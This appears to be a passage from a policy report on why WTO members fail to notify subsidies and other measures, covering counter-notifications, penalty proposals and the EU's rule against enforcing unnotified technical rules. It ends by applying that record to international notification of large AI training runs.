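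Market price support is roughly the gap between the price a government guarantees and a fixed reference price from the late 1980s, multiplied by the quantity of the crop eligible for the guarantee. Suppose a government guarantees farmers $300 a tonne, the reference price is $200, and farmers harvest 100 tonnes worth $30,000. If the whole harvest is eligible, the support is 100 × $100 = $10,000, or 33% of the harvest's value. If the government counts only the 40 tonnes it bought, the support is $4,000, or 13%, which is still above India's limit of 10%.

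When India calculates its support for farmers, it counts only the produce the government buys, while the United States and its co-sponsors argue that it should count all eligible produce. The two sides' figures differed widely in the co-sponsors' November 2024 filing, which covered 2021–22 and 2022–23, according to ThePrint's *India hits back in WTO over allegations that it supports domestic farmers*.

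| Support as a share of the crop's value | India's report | Co-sponsors' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 15.22% and 12.10% | Over 87% in both years |
| Wheat | 0.9% and 0.02% | 67% to 75% |

The quantity alone cannot explain the difference for wheat. If it did, India would have bought little more than 1% of its harvest in one year and almost none in the next, which is implausible for a country with a large public grain reserve. The two sides must also be using different price gaps, and state bonuses and currency conversion could both contribute.

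India called the filing a "baseless accusation" and argued that the agreement leaves some terms in the calculation unclear or undefined, and that the reference prices are out of date. So the dispute is partly about what the rules mean, which the committee does not rule on.

The filings have not changed India's method. In March 2026 the United States, Australia, Paraguay and Ukraine put India's rice support at 86% of the crop's value for 2023–24, according to *USTR Files Fourth WTO Counter Notification Against India's Rice and Wheat Subsidies* (2026) by USA Rice, an industry group that wants import tariffs on its competitors. When the Committee on Agriculture discussed the filing in May, India replied that the findings came from disputed data, according to SUFE's *Members discuss agriculture domestic support*.

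In April 2026 India again reported exceeding its rice limit, this time for the 2024–25 marketing year (Kanth 2026, writing in *Trade* for the advocacy organisation Third World Network). It has a good reason to report this. Under a 2013 ministerial decision, members agreed not to bring disputes over excess support from certain food-stockholding programmes, on conditions that include notification. This promise of legal protection seems to have produced an admission that counter-notifications had not.

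USA Rice has asked the US government for a formal dispute over Indian rice since the Obama administration. Kanth reported that by June 2026 the United States had only hinted at one.

### Who files counter-notifications

The US filings on China and India make up most of the known record.

| Date | Filed by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | United States | China: 200 measures, many provincial or local |
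| October 2014 | United States | China: 110 measures in several industries |
| October 2015 | United States | China: over 60 measures for strategic emerging industries |
| Spring 2016 | United States | China: over 40 fisheries measures |
| May 2018 | United States | India: wheat and rice |
| November 2018 | United States | India: cotton |
| February 2019 | United States, Canada | India: five pulses, such as chickpeas and lentils |
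| 2023 | United States and co-sponsors | India: wheat and rice |
| November 2024 | United States, Argentina, Australia, Canada, Ukraine | India: wheat and rice |
| March 2026 | United States, Australia, Paraguay, Ukraine | India: wheat and rice |

The cotton and pulses filings appear in USTR's *United States Issues WTO Counter Notification Against India's Market Price Support* (2018) and *United States Issues WTO Counter Notification Concerning India's Market Price Support* (2019). UkrAgroConsult's *Nations dispute India's wheat, rice support with WTO* describes the November 2024 filing as part of the longer series.

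The United States took part in all ten. In September 2026 Australia submitted a paper arguing that India's sugarcane support from 2018–19 to 2024–25 was far above the 10% limit, according to The Pioneer's *Australia flags India's sugarcane support as above WTO limit* (2026). Australia presented the paper as a request for clarification. If it counts as a counter-notification, the United States took part in ten of eleven, or 91%. Other governments may have made filings that attracted less attention, so the true share could be lower.

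All of these filings concern China or India, which report regularly enough for others to check what they leave out. Small and poor members owe most of the missing subsidy reports, but a trading partner gains little from investigating the subsidies of a country that exports almost nothing. Counter-notification has therefore challenged the completeness and accuracy of large economies' reports but has done little about reports that members never file.

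### Why other governments rarely use it

The research is expensive. In 2012 the US government set up a trade enforcement centre with staff from several agencies, including the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The centre's staff worked in languages including Mandarin, Spanish, Portuguese, Bahasa and Vietnamese, according to the 2017 report by USTR and the U.S. Department of Commerce. Its Mandarin speakers catalogued Chinese subsidies, and US officers in Beijing searched for original documents. The centre also did research in Russian to prepare questions about Russia's first subsidy report, according to USTR and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Subsidies Enforcement Annual Report to the Congress* (2016).

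The United States also had much of the material already. At the end of 2016 it had 37 countervailing duty orders on Chinese products, and each order required an investigation of Chinese subsidies. Few other governments have such files. Only ten members reported countervailing actions for the second half of 2023 and eight for the first half of 2024, according to the 2025 report by USTR and the U.S. Department of Commerce.

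Once one government has paid for the research, others can use it for free. Anyone can read the US translations of Chinese measures, so Japan or the EU would gain little from repeating the work. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to file, and the one with the most resources does nearly all the work.

Fear of retaliation may also hold governments back, though the evidence for this is indirect. In October 2016 the EU, Japan, Mexico and South Korea submitted a paper with the United States, asking the SCM Committee to examine how subsidies contribute to excess capacity in industries such as steel and aluminium. None of them had joined the US filings that listed particular Chinese programmes. They may have wanted to avoid confronting China, or been content to let the United States do the work. Filing jointly, as governments have done on Indian farm support, spreads the political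 risk.

A government that accuses another of poor reporting also invites scrutiny of its own record. India defended itself in 2024 by urging the co-sponsors to submit their own overdue reports first. It said Australia's report on farm support for 2020–21 was 1,000 days overdue, according to Third World Network.

Kwa and Lunenborg, who work for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, found similar gaps in the US record. In its March 2018 subsidy report, the United States answered the question about trade effects in much the same way for every programme, writing that they were difficult to determine. Members must also report new laws that significantly affect trade in services. The United States filed two such reports between 1995 and early 2018, compared with 58 from China and 122 from Albania. The EU filed none from 2000 to 2012. Kwa and Lunenborg concluded that no WTO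 member complies fully with all its notification duties.

India's reply makes a counter-notification look like a quarrel between two governments that both break the rules, which makes it politically easier to ignore, even though the reply does not make India's calculations correct.

### Written questions

A written question needs much less evidence than a counter-notification, because a government can ask about a programme it has only heard of. The other government may not answer, however. In November 2024 Türkiye sent the United States written questions about changes to its countervailing duty rules, and the United States replied three weeks later. China, by contrast, had left US questions about its subsidies unanswered for two years. The subject may explain much of the difference, since the US rules were already public and China's subsidies often were not.

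Questions can also draw attention to a measure that a government has not notified. India restricted rice exports in September 2022 and lifted most of the restrictions in October 2024. The Agreement on Agriculture requires advance notice of such restrictions, but according to ThePrint, India had notified neither the bans nor their partial removal. Members repeatedly asked in the Committee on Agriculture why India had restricted exports, how long the restrictions would last and when it would notify them. Australia, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those still asking in November 2024. Members hardly needed these questions to detect the restrictions, which had been visible in world markets for two years. The questions put the missing notification on record but did not lead India to submit it.

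The United States asks a large share of the questions in this committee too. It had submitted more questions than any other member for the May 2026 meeting, according to Kanth.

Many more members take part in trade policy reviews. *India WTO Trade Policy Review* (2026) reports that India's review in July 2026 drew 1,094 written questions and that 68 members took part. Every member is reviewed on a regular schedule, so asking a question does not single anyone out, which may be why more governments are willing to do it. However, the questions cover all trade policy, and only some concern missing notifications. Members asked India about topics ranging from production subsidies to mandatory quality standards.

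### Trade concerns and how many governments resolve

Governments can raise unnotified food-safety and product rules as specific trade concerns, often after an exporter alerts them. Other governments may support the concern, and the government that raised it can bring it back at every meeting until it is satisfied or gives up.

Members can also raise trade concerns in the Council for Trade in Goods. The table's WTO figures for the Goods Council cover concerns raised up to May 2026, and those for the SPS Committee exclude new concerns from its November 2026 meeting.

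| Outcome | Goods Council | SPS Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 46 (19%) | 326 (51%) |
| Partly resolved | 39 (16%) | 75 (12%) |
| Unresolved, or no information | 156 (65%) | 239 (37%) |
| Total since 1995 | 241 | 640 |

A concern counts as "resolved" when the government that raised it tells the Secretariat so. The Goods Council recently adopted this approach to match its committees. No one checks whether the other government changed its rule, so a concern might count as resolved because that government withdrew the rule, explained it better or agreed to an exception for one exporter. In any of these cases, it might still not have sent the missing notification.

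The figures also depend on how many governments reply when the Secretariat asks. In 2026 it contacted 39 members about SPS concerns that they had not raised since November 2024, and 25 replied. They reported 55 concerns as resolved and 19 as partly resolved. Unless the Secretariat had already recorded some of these, the replies account for 74 of the 401 concerns recorded as resolved or partly resolved since 1995, or 18%. The 14 members that did not reply may know of other resolved concerns. The resolution rates are therefore probably too low, although some governments may have dropped a concern without getting what they wanted.

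The SPS Committee's higher rate does not prove that it settles disputes better. Food-safety officials can often resolve technical questions, such as how to certify a shipment, among themselves. Concerns that reach the Goods Council probably include more disputes that a specialist committee has already failed to settle.

The figures also do not separate concerns about missing notifications from other concerns. At the November 2026 meeting, members raised 78 SPS concerns, five of them new. The new ones included EU limits on pesticide residues and Japan's delay in approving beef from Paraguay. The complaints were about the content of a measure or a delayed decision, and the WTO's summary does not mention a missing notification in any of them. Downes's audit of EU food measures suggests that many unnotified rules may never prompt a complaint.

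### Independent monitors

Researchers can look for measures without waiting for governments to report them. Global Trade Alert, which the economist Simon Evenett launched in 2009, records government measures that affect foreign trade, mostly from official gazettes, ministry websites and company filings. It can record subsidies that governments have not notified, but only if information about them is public. An entry does not establish that WTO rules required the government to notify the measure.

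The OECD studies the companies that receive support. Besides aluminium firms, it has examined 21 large semiconductor companies, which together earned about two-thirds of the industry's revenue in 2018. Its researchers used company accounts and other public sources because governments had published too little. The 2025 report by USTR and the U.S. Department of Commerce describes the results.

Some of this support does not appear as a subsidy in a government budget. Suppose a state bank lends a chipmaker $1 billion at 3% interest when a commercial lender would charge 5%. The company saves $20 million a year, but the government pays no grant that an official could report. The OECD estimates such savings by comparing what companies pay with what they would probably have paid on the market. It makes a similar estimate when a state fund buys shares and accepts a lower return than private investors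 would.

In the semiconductor study, six companies with government investors received $5–15 billion in support through such share purchases. China provided 86% of this kind of support in the sample and 98% of the support through cheap loans. The OECD also estimated that cheap energy across a range of industries was worth between $63 billion and $155 billion from 2010 to 2020. That range is wide, so the results depend heavily on what researchers assume the market price would have been.

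Like the OECD's aluminium figure, these totals do not measure how much governments failed to notify, because the SCM Agreement may not cover some of the support.

The OECD has been extending this work. According to Kanth, the EU pointed to a forthcoming OECD database at the SCM Committee's April 2026 meeting, which covers subsidies to 482 large manufacturers in 14 industries from 2005 to 2022. This approach would be harder to apply to thousands of small recipients, such as farms or fishing boats, whose owners rarely publish accounts.

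## Proposals to penalise, help or simplify

WTO members have argued since 2017 about what to do when governments do not submit required notifications. The United States wanted penalties, while many developing countries wanted help and lighter duties. By late 2026 members had agreed on little more than better ways of measuring the problem.

### The penalties the United States proposed

The United States circulated a draft decision on notifications in October 2017, but ministers did not agree to it at their Buenos Aires conference that December. The United States tried again in November 2018 with Argentina, Costa Rica, the EU and Japan as co-sponsors, soon joined by Australia and Taiwan. Kwa and Lunenborg reprint the 2018 text, which covered thirteen agreements and decisions on trade in goods.

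The sponsors adapted the penalties that the WTO already applies to members that fall behind on their dues.

| Time overdue | Existing penalties for unpaid dues | Proposed penalties for missing notifications |
|---|---|---|
| One to two years | Cannot chair WTO bodies; Secretariat stops sending documents; named in reports to the General Council | Cannot chair WTO bodies; others may ignore its questions in trade policy reviews; pays a supplement on its dues; named in reports to the General Council |
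| Two to three years | Also loses access to the members' website | Also becomes an "inactive member" and speaks after all other members |
| Over three years | Also becomes an "inactive member" and loses most training | No further step |

The proposed penalties were harsher in some ways, since they included a fine and made a member "inactive" a year sooner. The sponsors provisionally set the fine at 5% of a member's dues, so a small country that owed $30,000 in dues would have paid an extra $1,500.

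A developing country could avoid the penalties by listing the reports it lacked the capacity to file and the help it needed. It could also let the Secretariat research a report and submit it with the country's approval. Governments unable to report would thus identify themselves, and the penalties would fall on those that chose not to report.

This exemption would have worked badly in practice because WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) cites a British estimate that more than three-quarters of members have access to special treatment for developing countries. China could have claimed the exemption in 2018 by submitting a list.

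The draft also encouraged members to counter-notify "at any time" under all thirteen instruments, including the SPS and TBT Agreements, which do not provide for counter-notification. But the penalties would not have covered most ad hoc notifications, so a government that never notified a draft food-safety rule would not have been penalised.

### The case against penalties

Developing countries told the General Council that penalties were the wrong response to a shortage of staff and money. Kwa and Lunenborg point out that a WTO working group had recognised this shortage in 1996, and add that workshops cannot make up for missing officials. They also note that small governments lack the staff to use other countries' notifications, so they would bear more of the burden and benefit less.

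They also found that the text penalised members for not filing a "complete" notification but did not say who would judge completeness. The Secretariat might have had to decide whether a government had cooperated with it, which could have damaged its neutrality.

Missing reports from earlier years would also have counted. By early 2018 the United States had not answered the annual questionnaire on import licences for 2001 to 2005 or for 2007, and Japan had missed it for four years. On Kwa and Lunenborg's reading, the proposal's main sponsors would therefore have been liable.

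The sponsors' draft was more lenient about farm reports. Members should file these within 90 to 120 days of the end of the year, but the draft allowed two years. The United States was usually at least two years behind on its own reports. Kwa and Lunenborg also describe a 2017 request by four African cotton producers for more detail on farm payments that rich countries classify as harmless to trade. The United States and others refused to engage with it.

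They argue less convincingly that members three years behind on their dues would be punished twice, because these members lose access to training and so could not ask for the help that would spare them the new penalties. But the exemption required a government only to say what help it needed, which it could do without receiving any.

The African Group, Cuba, India and Oman made a counterproposal in July 2019, *An Inclusive Approach to Transparency and Notification Requirements in the WTO* (2019). They rejected penalties and any new duties for developing countries. They asked for simpler forms and longer deadlines, and wanted anyone proposing stricter duties to show evidence that these would address the causes of missing reports. They also opposed counter-notification where existing agreements do not provide for it.

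The proposal would require more of rich countries, which would have to file final farm reports within 120 days, report new rules on services properly, and notify the percentage equivalent of tariffs that they charge by weight or quantity. Kanth reported that South Africa's ambassador, Xolelwa Mlumbi-Peter, introduced the proposal in the General Council and said that developed countries "must lead by example".

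The proposal also criticised the WTO itself because committee meetings clash, many informal negotiations have no minutes, and small delegations depend on translation. A government with two officials in Geneva has to choose between attending these meetings and writing reports.

### How the arguments fit the evidence

The United States was right that governments face almost no consequences for failing to notify, and that staff shortages do not explain every gap in reporting. But the penalties it proposed applied mainly to missing reports, which are largely a problem among small and poor members. The most damaging omissions are probably in reports that large economies file on time.

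The decision rule from the discussion of motives shows how large a penalty would have to be. Reporting the harmless training scheme was worth $10,000 to the government and cost $15,000 to prepare. Everyone can see when a scheduled report is missing, so the chance of detection is close to 1 and any penalty above about $5,000 would be enough. Reporting the battery export grant also carried an exposure of $40,000, so the penalty would have to exceed about $45,000. Even then, the government could avoid the penalty by filing a report that left out the grant.

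Small penalties might therefore have produced many more reports, mostly from governments with little to hide. More counter-notifications might have exposed some omissions, but the United States (2025) later described its own counter-notifications as "band-aids on a gushing wound".

The opponents' case fits the poorest members best. The opponents also wanted more technical assistance, but few governments accepted the Secretariat's offer of help with subsidy reports. Simpler help may work better. For the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which covers customs procedures, the Secretariat emailed members about overdue notifications and attached the form and examples. Ten members then sent 12 notifications, according to the WTO's *Secretariat Outreach Work on Overdue Transparency Notifications and Broken Links* (2025). In November 2025, 61 were still listed as overdue, so the emails cleared at most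 a fifth of the backlog. These notifications are also easy to prepare, since they mostly give facts such as contact points.

Hoda makes the most specific case for simplification. The questionnaire on import licences dates from 1971 and still asks about bilateral quotas, which were common under a textiles arrangement that has since ended. He would drop several questions that have no basis in the licensing agreement, such as whether the government considered alternatives to licensing. The form for quantitative restrictions has a second section for information that officials could include in the first.

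Asking for fewer reports would save more work than shortening the forms. Hoda suggests that the poorest and smallest members report every five years, or only when the WTO reviews their trade policy. The one-time statement on anti-dumping duties is evidence that less frequent reporting can work.

A lighter duty would raise the submission rate without producing any more information. By April 2026, 84 of 164 members (51%) had filed subsidy reports for 2021. If the 35 least-developed members had been exempt, the rate would have been roughly 55% to 65%, depending on how many of them were among the 84. Other governments would lose little, because these countries account for a tiny share of world trade.

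### How the proposal lost its penalties

According to Hoda, the sponsors dropped the fine in one of the first revisions and, by the twelfth, had removed all the penalties and the encouragement to counter-notify. They kept the proposals for a section on notifications in each trade policy review and for a new working group, which would now also consider simpler forms.

India (2022) welcomed the changes in the ninth revision but did not become a sponsor. In July 2022 Inside Trade reported that more than a third of members were co-sponsors, including Brazil. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), which Wolfe co-wrote, gives the number as 57, presumably including the EU's 27 member states.

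Members still did not adopt the draft. Hoda considered its scope the main remaining dispute, because India and China wanted the working group to cover services and intellectual property as well as goods. He thought that proposing penalties had been "a false step" that might have delayed agreement by several years. That is plausible, but the penalties were not the only obstacle, since members had not agreed on the milder version either.

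In March 2026 the United States acknowledged that its proposals for assistance and penalties had not been welcome and called for a different approach. It took up the idea, from the European Union's *EU Submission on WTO Reform*, that notified measures should receive better treatment than unnotified ones.

Under the US version, a government would first have a chance to correct the omission. If it did not, members harmed by the measure could immediately take action in proportion to the harm. A missing notification alone would not justify blocking all imports of the product. The United States left the details to negotiations on each agreement. On subsidies, for example, members might let an importing country impose countervailing duties on an unnotified grant with less evidence than usual.

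This approach fits the evidence on motives better than the 2018 draft does. The penalty would apply to the measure that a government has reason to hide, and a poor country whose subsidies harm nobody would face none. But other governments would still have to discover the measure, and someone would have to decide whether it was notifiable. With no working Appellate Body, the government that wanted to retaliate might make that decision itself.

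India objected on these grounds at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, warned members against using transparency rules to justify trade retaliation, according to Madhyamam's *India warns WTO against misuse of transparency norms in trade disputes*. The African Group opposed tighter rules that would mainly burden countries with little money and technology, according to Third World Network.

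### What members agreed instead

The most concrete result so far is the yearly report on 92 notification requirements, which the Goods Council ordered in November 2026. According to the WTO, the Secretariat will prepare the report using notifications to 18 WTO bodies and improve the WTO's online notifications portal, and members will discuss further changes in 2027.

The report's timeliness figures would help separate late notifications from missing ones, which until now has required piecing together the counts that committee chairs read out. They would be most useful if the Secretariat published them for each member and cycle. They are unlikely to change behaviour much on their own, because governments could already see who had not filed.

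The decision keeps one modest part of the 2018 draft, a request that committees assess and report on compliance every year. The TBT Committee's guidelines from the same month cover only notifications that members choose to send.

Broader reform has gone slowly. According to Trade β Blog, the discussions in Yaoundé produced no meaningful outcome. Talks have since resumed under the General Council in four tracks, and the "level playing field" track covers notifications. In October 2026 members in that track reviewed a Secretariat presentation on notifications and continued discussing compliance, according to the WTO (2026). Kazakhstan's ambassador was about to replace Peru's as facilitator. Members planned to review progress on 9 December and wanted a clearer plan for the next ministerial conference.

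### The EU's penalty: unnotified rules that courts will not enforce

The European Union has a penalty that applies without a committee's decision. Under Directive 2015/1535, a member state that drafts a technical rule for products or online services must send the draft to the European Commission, which passes it to the other member states. The state must then normally wait three months before adopting the rule. If another state or the Commission objects in detail, the wait for a product rule increases to six months.

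The penalty comes from a 1996 judgment on an earlier version of the directive. A company called CIA Security sold a burglar alarm in Belgium, and two competitors asked a Belgian court to stop it from trading, partly because the alarm lacked the approval that Belgian rules required. Belgium had not notified those rules. The EU's Court of Justice held that the duty to notify was clear enough for individuals to rely on, and that national courts must refuse to apply an unnotified technical rule against them.

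If a member state bans a type of battery without notifying the ban and fines a shop for selling one, the shop can challenge the fine on that ground, and the judge must set the ban aside. Companies and their lawyers therefore have a reason to look for missing notifications, and a government that skips the procedure risks being unable to enforce its rule. In 2000 the Court extended the penalty to a rule on olive oil labels that Italy had notified but adopted before the waiting period ended.

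The judgment had a visible effect in the Netherlands, where the government discovered in 1997 that it had failed to notify several hundred rules and then sent a large batch of them to Brussels. However, there is no submission rate for these drafts, and other changes in EU law may also have encouraged reporting.

Under this penalty, a court may have to set aside a sensible safety rule because officials forgot to send a document. The Court of Justice limited this risk in 1998, when a Dutch driver charged with drink-driving argued that the Netherlands had not notified its technical rules for breathalysers. The Court held that prosecutors could still use the breath test as evidence. The penalty also works only if someone challenges the rule, so it does not suit subsidies, because a company that receives an unnotified grant has no wish to have it set aside. The EU deals with subsidies separately,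 by recovering unlawful aid.

The WTO has no equivalent because private companies generally cannot use its rules in national courts. The US law that put the WTO agreements into effect bars private parties from challenging government measures for breaching them. The EU's Court of Justice has held that, in principle, nobody can use WTO rules to challenge the validity of EU law. An exporter that faces an unnotified rule must therefore persuade its own government to complain at the WTO.

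The WTO duty is also harder for a judge to apply. The EU directive covers technical rules whether or not they are likely to affect trade significantly, and sets a fixed waiting period. Under the TBT Agreement, a judge would have to decide whether a rule might significantly affect trade and whether the government had allowed a "reasonable time" for comments. Members could write a clearer duty, but they would have to let private companies enforce it against them in court. The United States and the EU, which both sponsored the 2018 penalties, do not allow this for any of their existing WTO obligations.

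## What the record predicts for notifying AI training runs

The European Union, whose courts refuse to enforce product rules that a government failed to notify, also requires companies to notify the European Commission of their largest AI models. An international duty would add a report from the state to other states, and the WTO record is mostly evidence about that added report.

### The EU duty

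The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm. It presumes this risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the company developing the model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

A company that trains a model with 10^26 operations at a steady pace over 100 days crosses the 10^25 threshold on day 10. If it had not foreseen this, it would have until day 24 to notify. But companies reserve the chips for a run of this size well in advance, so the two weeks would normally start before the training does. The European Commission, in a note on its enforcement powers, likewise writes that companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Subsidy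 reports, by contrast, describe money that a government has often already spent.

A company can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter rules apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company therefore cannot decline to notify because it doubts the risk, whereas a government that doubts whether a grant is a subsidy can leave it out of its notification.

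The European Commission does not appear to have published the number of models that companies have notified. Article 52 also requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but no list seems to be public yet. In its note on the enforcement powers, the Commission wrote only that its AI Office had received information from companies and held technical talks with them. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a submission rate.

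The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

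The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies received requests.

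The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states, to ensure full enforcement, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market to follow the Commission's requests. This suggests that the Commission had not yet used these powers. The Commission's resources are modest. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

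### What companies have filed under a neighbouring duty

Another part of the AI Act gives a rough idea of how companies respond to reporting duties. Since August 2025 they have had to publish a summary of the data used to train each new general-purpose model. Four months later, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported finding no meaningful summaries, although OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models since the duty began.

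The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin searched again when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) implies a submission rate of about 66% (39 of 59). The true rate is uncertain because some summaries cover several models and AIAL had to judge which models needed one. AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, although several others had recently released models.

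The threat of fines probably explains some of the improvement, since many summaries appeared around the time the Commission could first impose fines. Companies had also had a year to learn the rules. But most of the summaries earned about a C for transparency and lower grades for usefulness. None named the websites the company had crawled, although the form asks for them. As with subsidies, a count of reports would overstate how much information readers received.

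In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller companies had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, according to Bertuzzi (2026) of the news service MLex. Large companies have more staff to prepare reports, so their hesitation seems to come more from worry about exposure than from a lack of capacity.

### A revoked US duty and proposed international ones

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* notes that this duty overlapped with the EU's but used a different threshold. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations fell under the EU rule but not the American one. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, so the duty lasted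 less than fifteen months. WTO members have neglected their notification duties for decades, but no single government can abolish those duties.

The draft treaty on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI, goes much further. Under Article IV, states would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and declare those between 10^22 and 10^24 to an international agency before they start. The ban begins at a tenth of the EU threshold, so it would rule out training any model large enough to require notification in the EU today.

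A declaration under this treaty would include all the training code and an estimate of the total compute. The agency's staff would also get supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, unless the agency extended the deadline. It could also monitor the run and order a pause. Starting a run without a declaration would mean starting it without permission, which is a much clearer breach than filing a WTO report late.

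| | EU AI Act | US order, 2023–2025 | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10^25, added up over the model's training | 10^26 | 10^22 for each run |
| Who reports to whom | Company to the Commission | Company to the US government | State to an international agency |
| Latest time to report | Two weeks after crossing the threshold | Set by the Commerce Department | Before the run starts |
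| Main consequence of silence | Fine, or withdrawal of the model | US legal penalties | Breach of the treaty |

Another approach would spare states from declaring each run. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whether each country's AI regulation met common standards. Countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. The organisation could check whether a country's system for collecting company reports worked, which nobody does for WTO notifications. The risk of losing exports would also give governments a reason to keep their certificates.

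Governments are at an earlier stage. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Finland and Norway had won support from 20 other countries by October 2026 for an international body to monitor AI safety. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, but neither plan yet creates a duty to notify.

### The reporting chain

An international body would learn of a run only if the company told its state and the state passed the information on. The share of the world's runs that the body hears about is therefore:

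coverage = sum over all states of (h × a × r)

Here h is the state's share of all notifiable runs, a is the share of the state's runs that companies report to it, and r is the share of those reports that it passes on. A WTO submission rate counts how many states filed, so it leaves out h and a.

Suppose ten states have joined an agreement and together host 40 notifiable runs a year. Nine of the states report, so the submission rate is 90% in every row of the table.

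| Situation | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The silent state hosts 2 runs | 38 of 40 runs (95%) |
| The silent state hosts 20 runs | 20 of 40 runs (50%) |
| It hosts 20, and companies elsewhere report only nine in ten of theirs | 18 of 40 runs (45%) |
| It hosts 20, and each is three times as large as those elsewhere | 20 of 40 runs, but 25% of the compute |

If 90 more countries with no runs joined and filed nil notifications, the submission rate would rise to 99% while coverage stayed the same. Subsidy notifications show the opposite pattern. Fewer than half of the members have filed for 2025, but those that have account for at least two-thirds of world GDP. For training runs, the submission rate could be high even with a large gap in coverage, so an agency would need to weight states by the compute they host.

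The example is plausible because many of the leading developers are American, and Uuk reports that the United States opposes international regulation of AI. If it stayed out, an agreement could have many members that notify diligently and still miss most of the largest runs.

It also matters which state has to report, because a company based in one country may rent a data centre in a second and sell the model in a third. The EU duty depends on the model reaching the EU market, wherever the company trained it. The draft treaty covers runs by any entity within a state's jurisdiction, so two states might each leave the report to the other. Requiring both to report would prevent this and let the agency compare the two reports to find omissions.

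### Less trouble with capacity, more with exposure

The WTO's poorest members miss many notifications because they have too few officials, but very few of them would host a frontier training run. The companies that train the largest models have lawyers and must track their compute to run their business, so notifying a run would rarely require the difficult search through ministries and provinces that delays a subsidy report.

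A government could have a single agency receive the company reports and pass them on. Carcelli's findings on foreign aid suggest that this would help. But even simple filings can be late when a government does not treat them as urgent. EU member states had to tell the Commission by August 2025 which office would be their single contact point for enforcing parts of the AI Act. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to the Chinese journalist Gao Ya (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The other 19 were late even though the EU has far stronger enforcement than the WTO.

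Exposure is likely to matter more for training runs than for subsidies. A notice that a company will start a run of 10^27 operations in March and finish it in June would let rivals estimate when its next model will appear and how many chips it has. If the state is using the model for defence, the notice may reveal part of a military plan. The Commission needs only enough information to show that a model meets the threshold, but the draft treaty requires training code, and a leak of that code would expose the company's most valuable secrets.

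In terms of the decision rule from the discussion of motives, a report on a training run takes little work to prepare but creates a lot of exposure. For a commercial model that a company is about to advertise, most of this exposure disappears on release day, so companies and states will probably report these runs fairly reliably. They will want to leave out runs for models they intend to keep secret.

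Most large economies in the WTO file their subsidy reports, but they may leave out the programmes that other governments would most want to see. If the United States and China joined an agreement on notifying training runs, both would probably file something, since a missing report from either would be obvious. But they would probably declare mostly commercial runs that the world already knew about.

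### How well a compute threshold works as a definition

Deciding whether a grant is notifiable takes legal judgement, but a company can calculate whether a training run crosses a compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two methods for calculating compute. One uses the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. The other uses the model's architecture and how much data it processed. The Commission considers compute fairly easy for companies to estimate, but an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

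A numerical threshold leaves less to argue about than the word "specific" in the subsidy rules, so disputes shift to what a company has to count toward it and which models the duty covers.

Splitting a run is the obvious way around a threshold. A company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, pause, then continue with another 9 × 10^24. The EU counts compute cumulatively, so the model would cross its threshold during the second stage. The draft treaty sets its limits for each run, so it would have to define when two stages count as one run.

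Changes by another company are harder to deal with. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a second company could use another 9 × 10^24 to modify it without becoming a provider. The rule spares thousands of small firms paperwork, but the first company may not know about the improved model, and the second doesn't have to notify the Commission of it.

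Better training methods can also make a fixed threshold miss increasingly capable models. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, matching a model that took 10^25 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, and the new model would not be notifiable. The Commission has to adjust the threshold as technology changes, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced ones. An international agreement would need similar provisions. WTO members still use their 1971 questionnaire on import licences, whereas the draft treaty lets the agency's staff change its thresholds through a set procedure, which would be much quicker than renegotiating the text.

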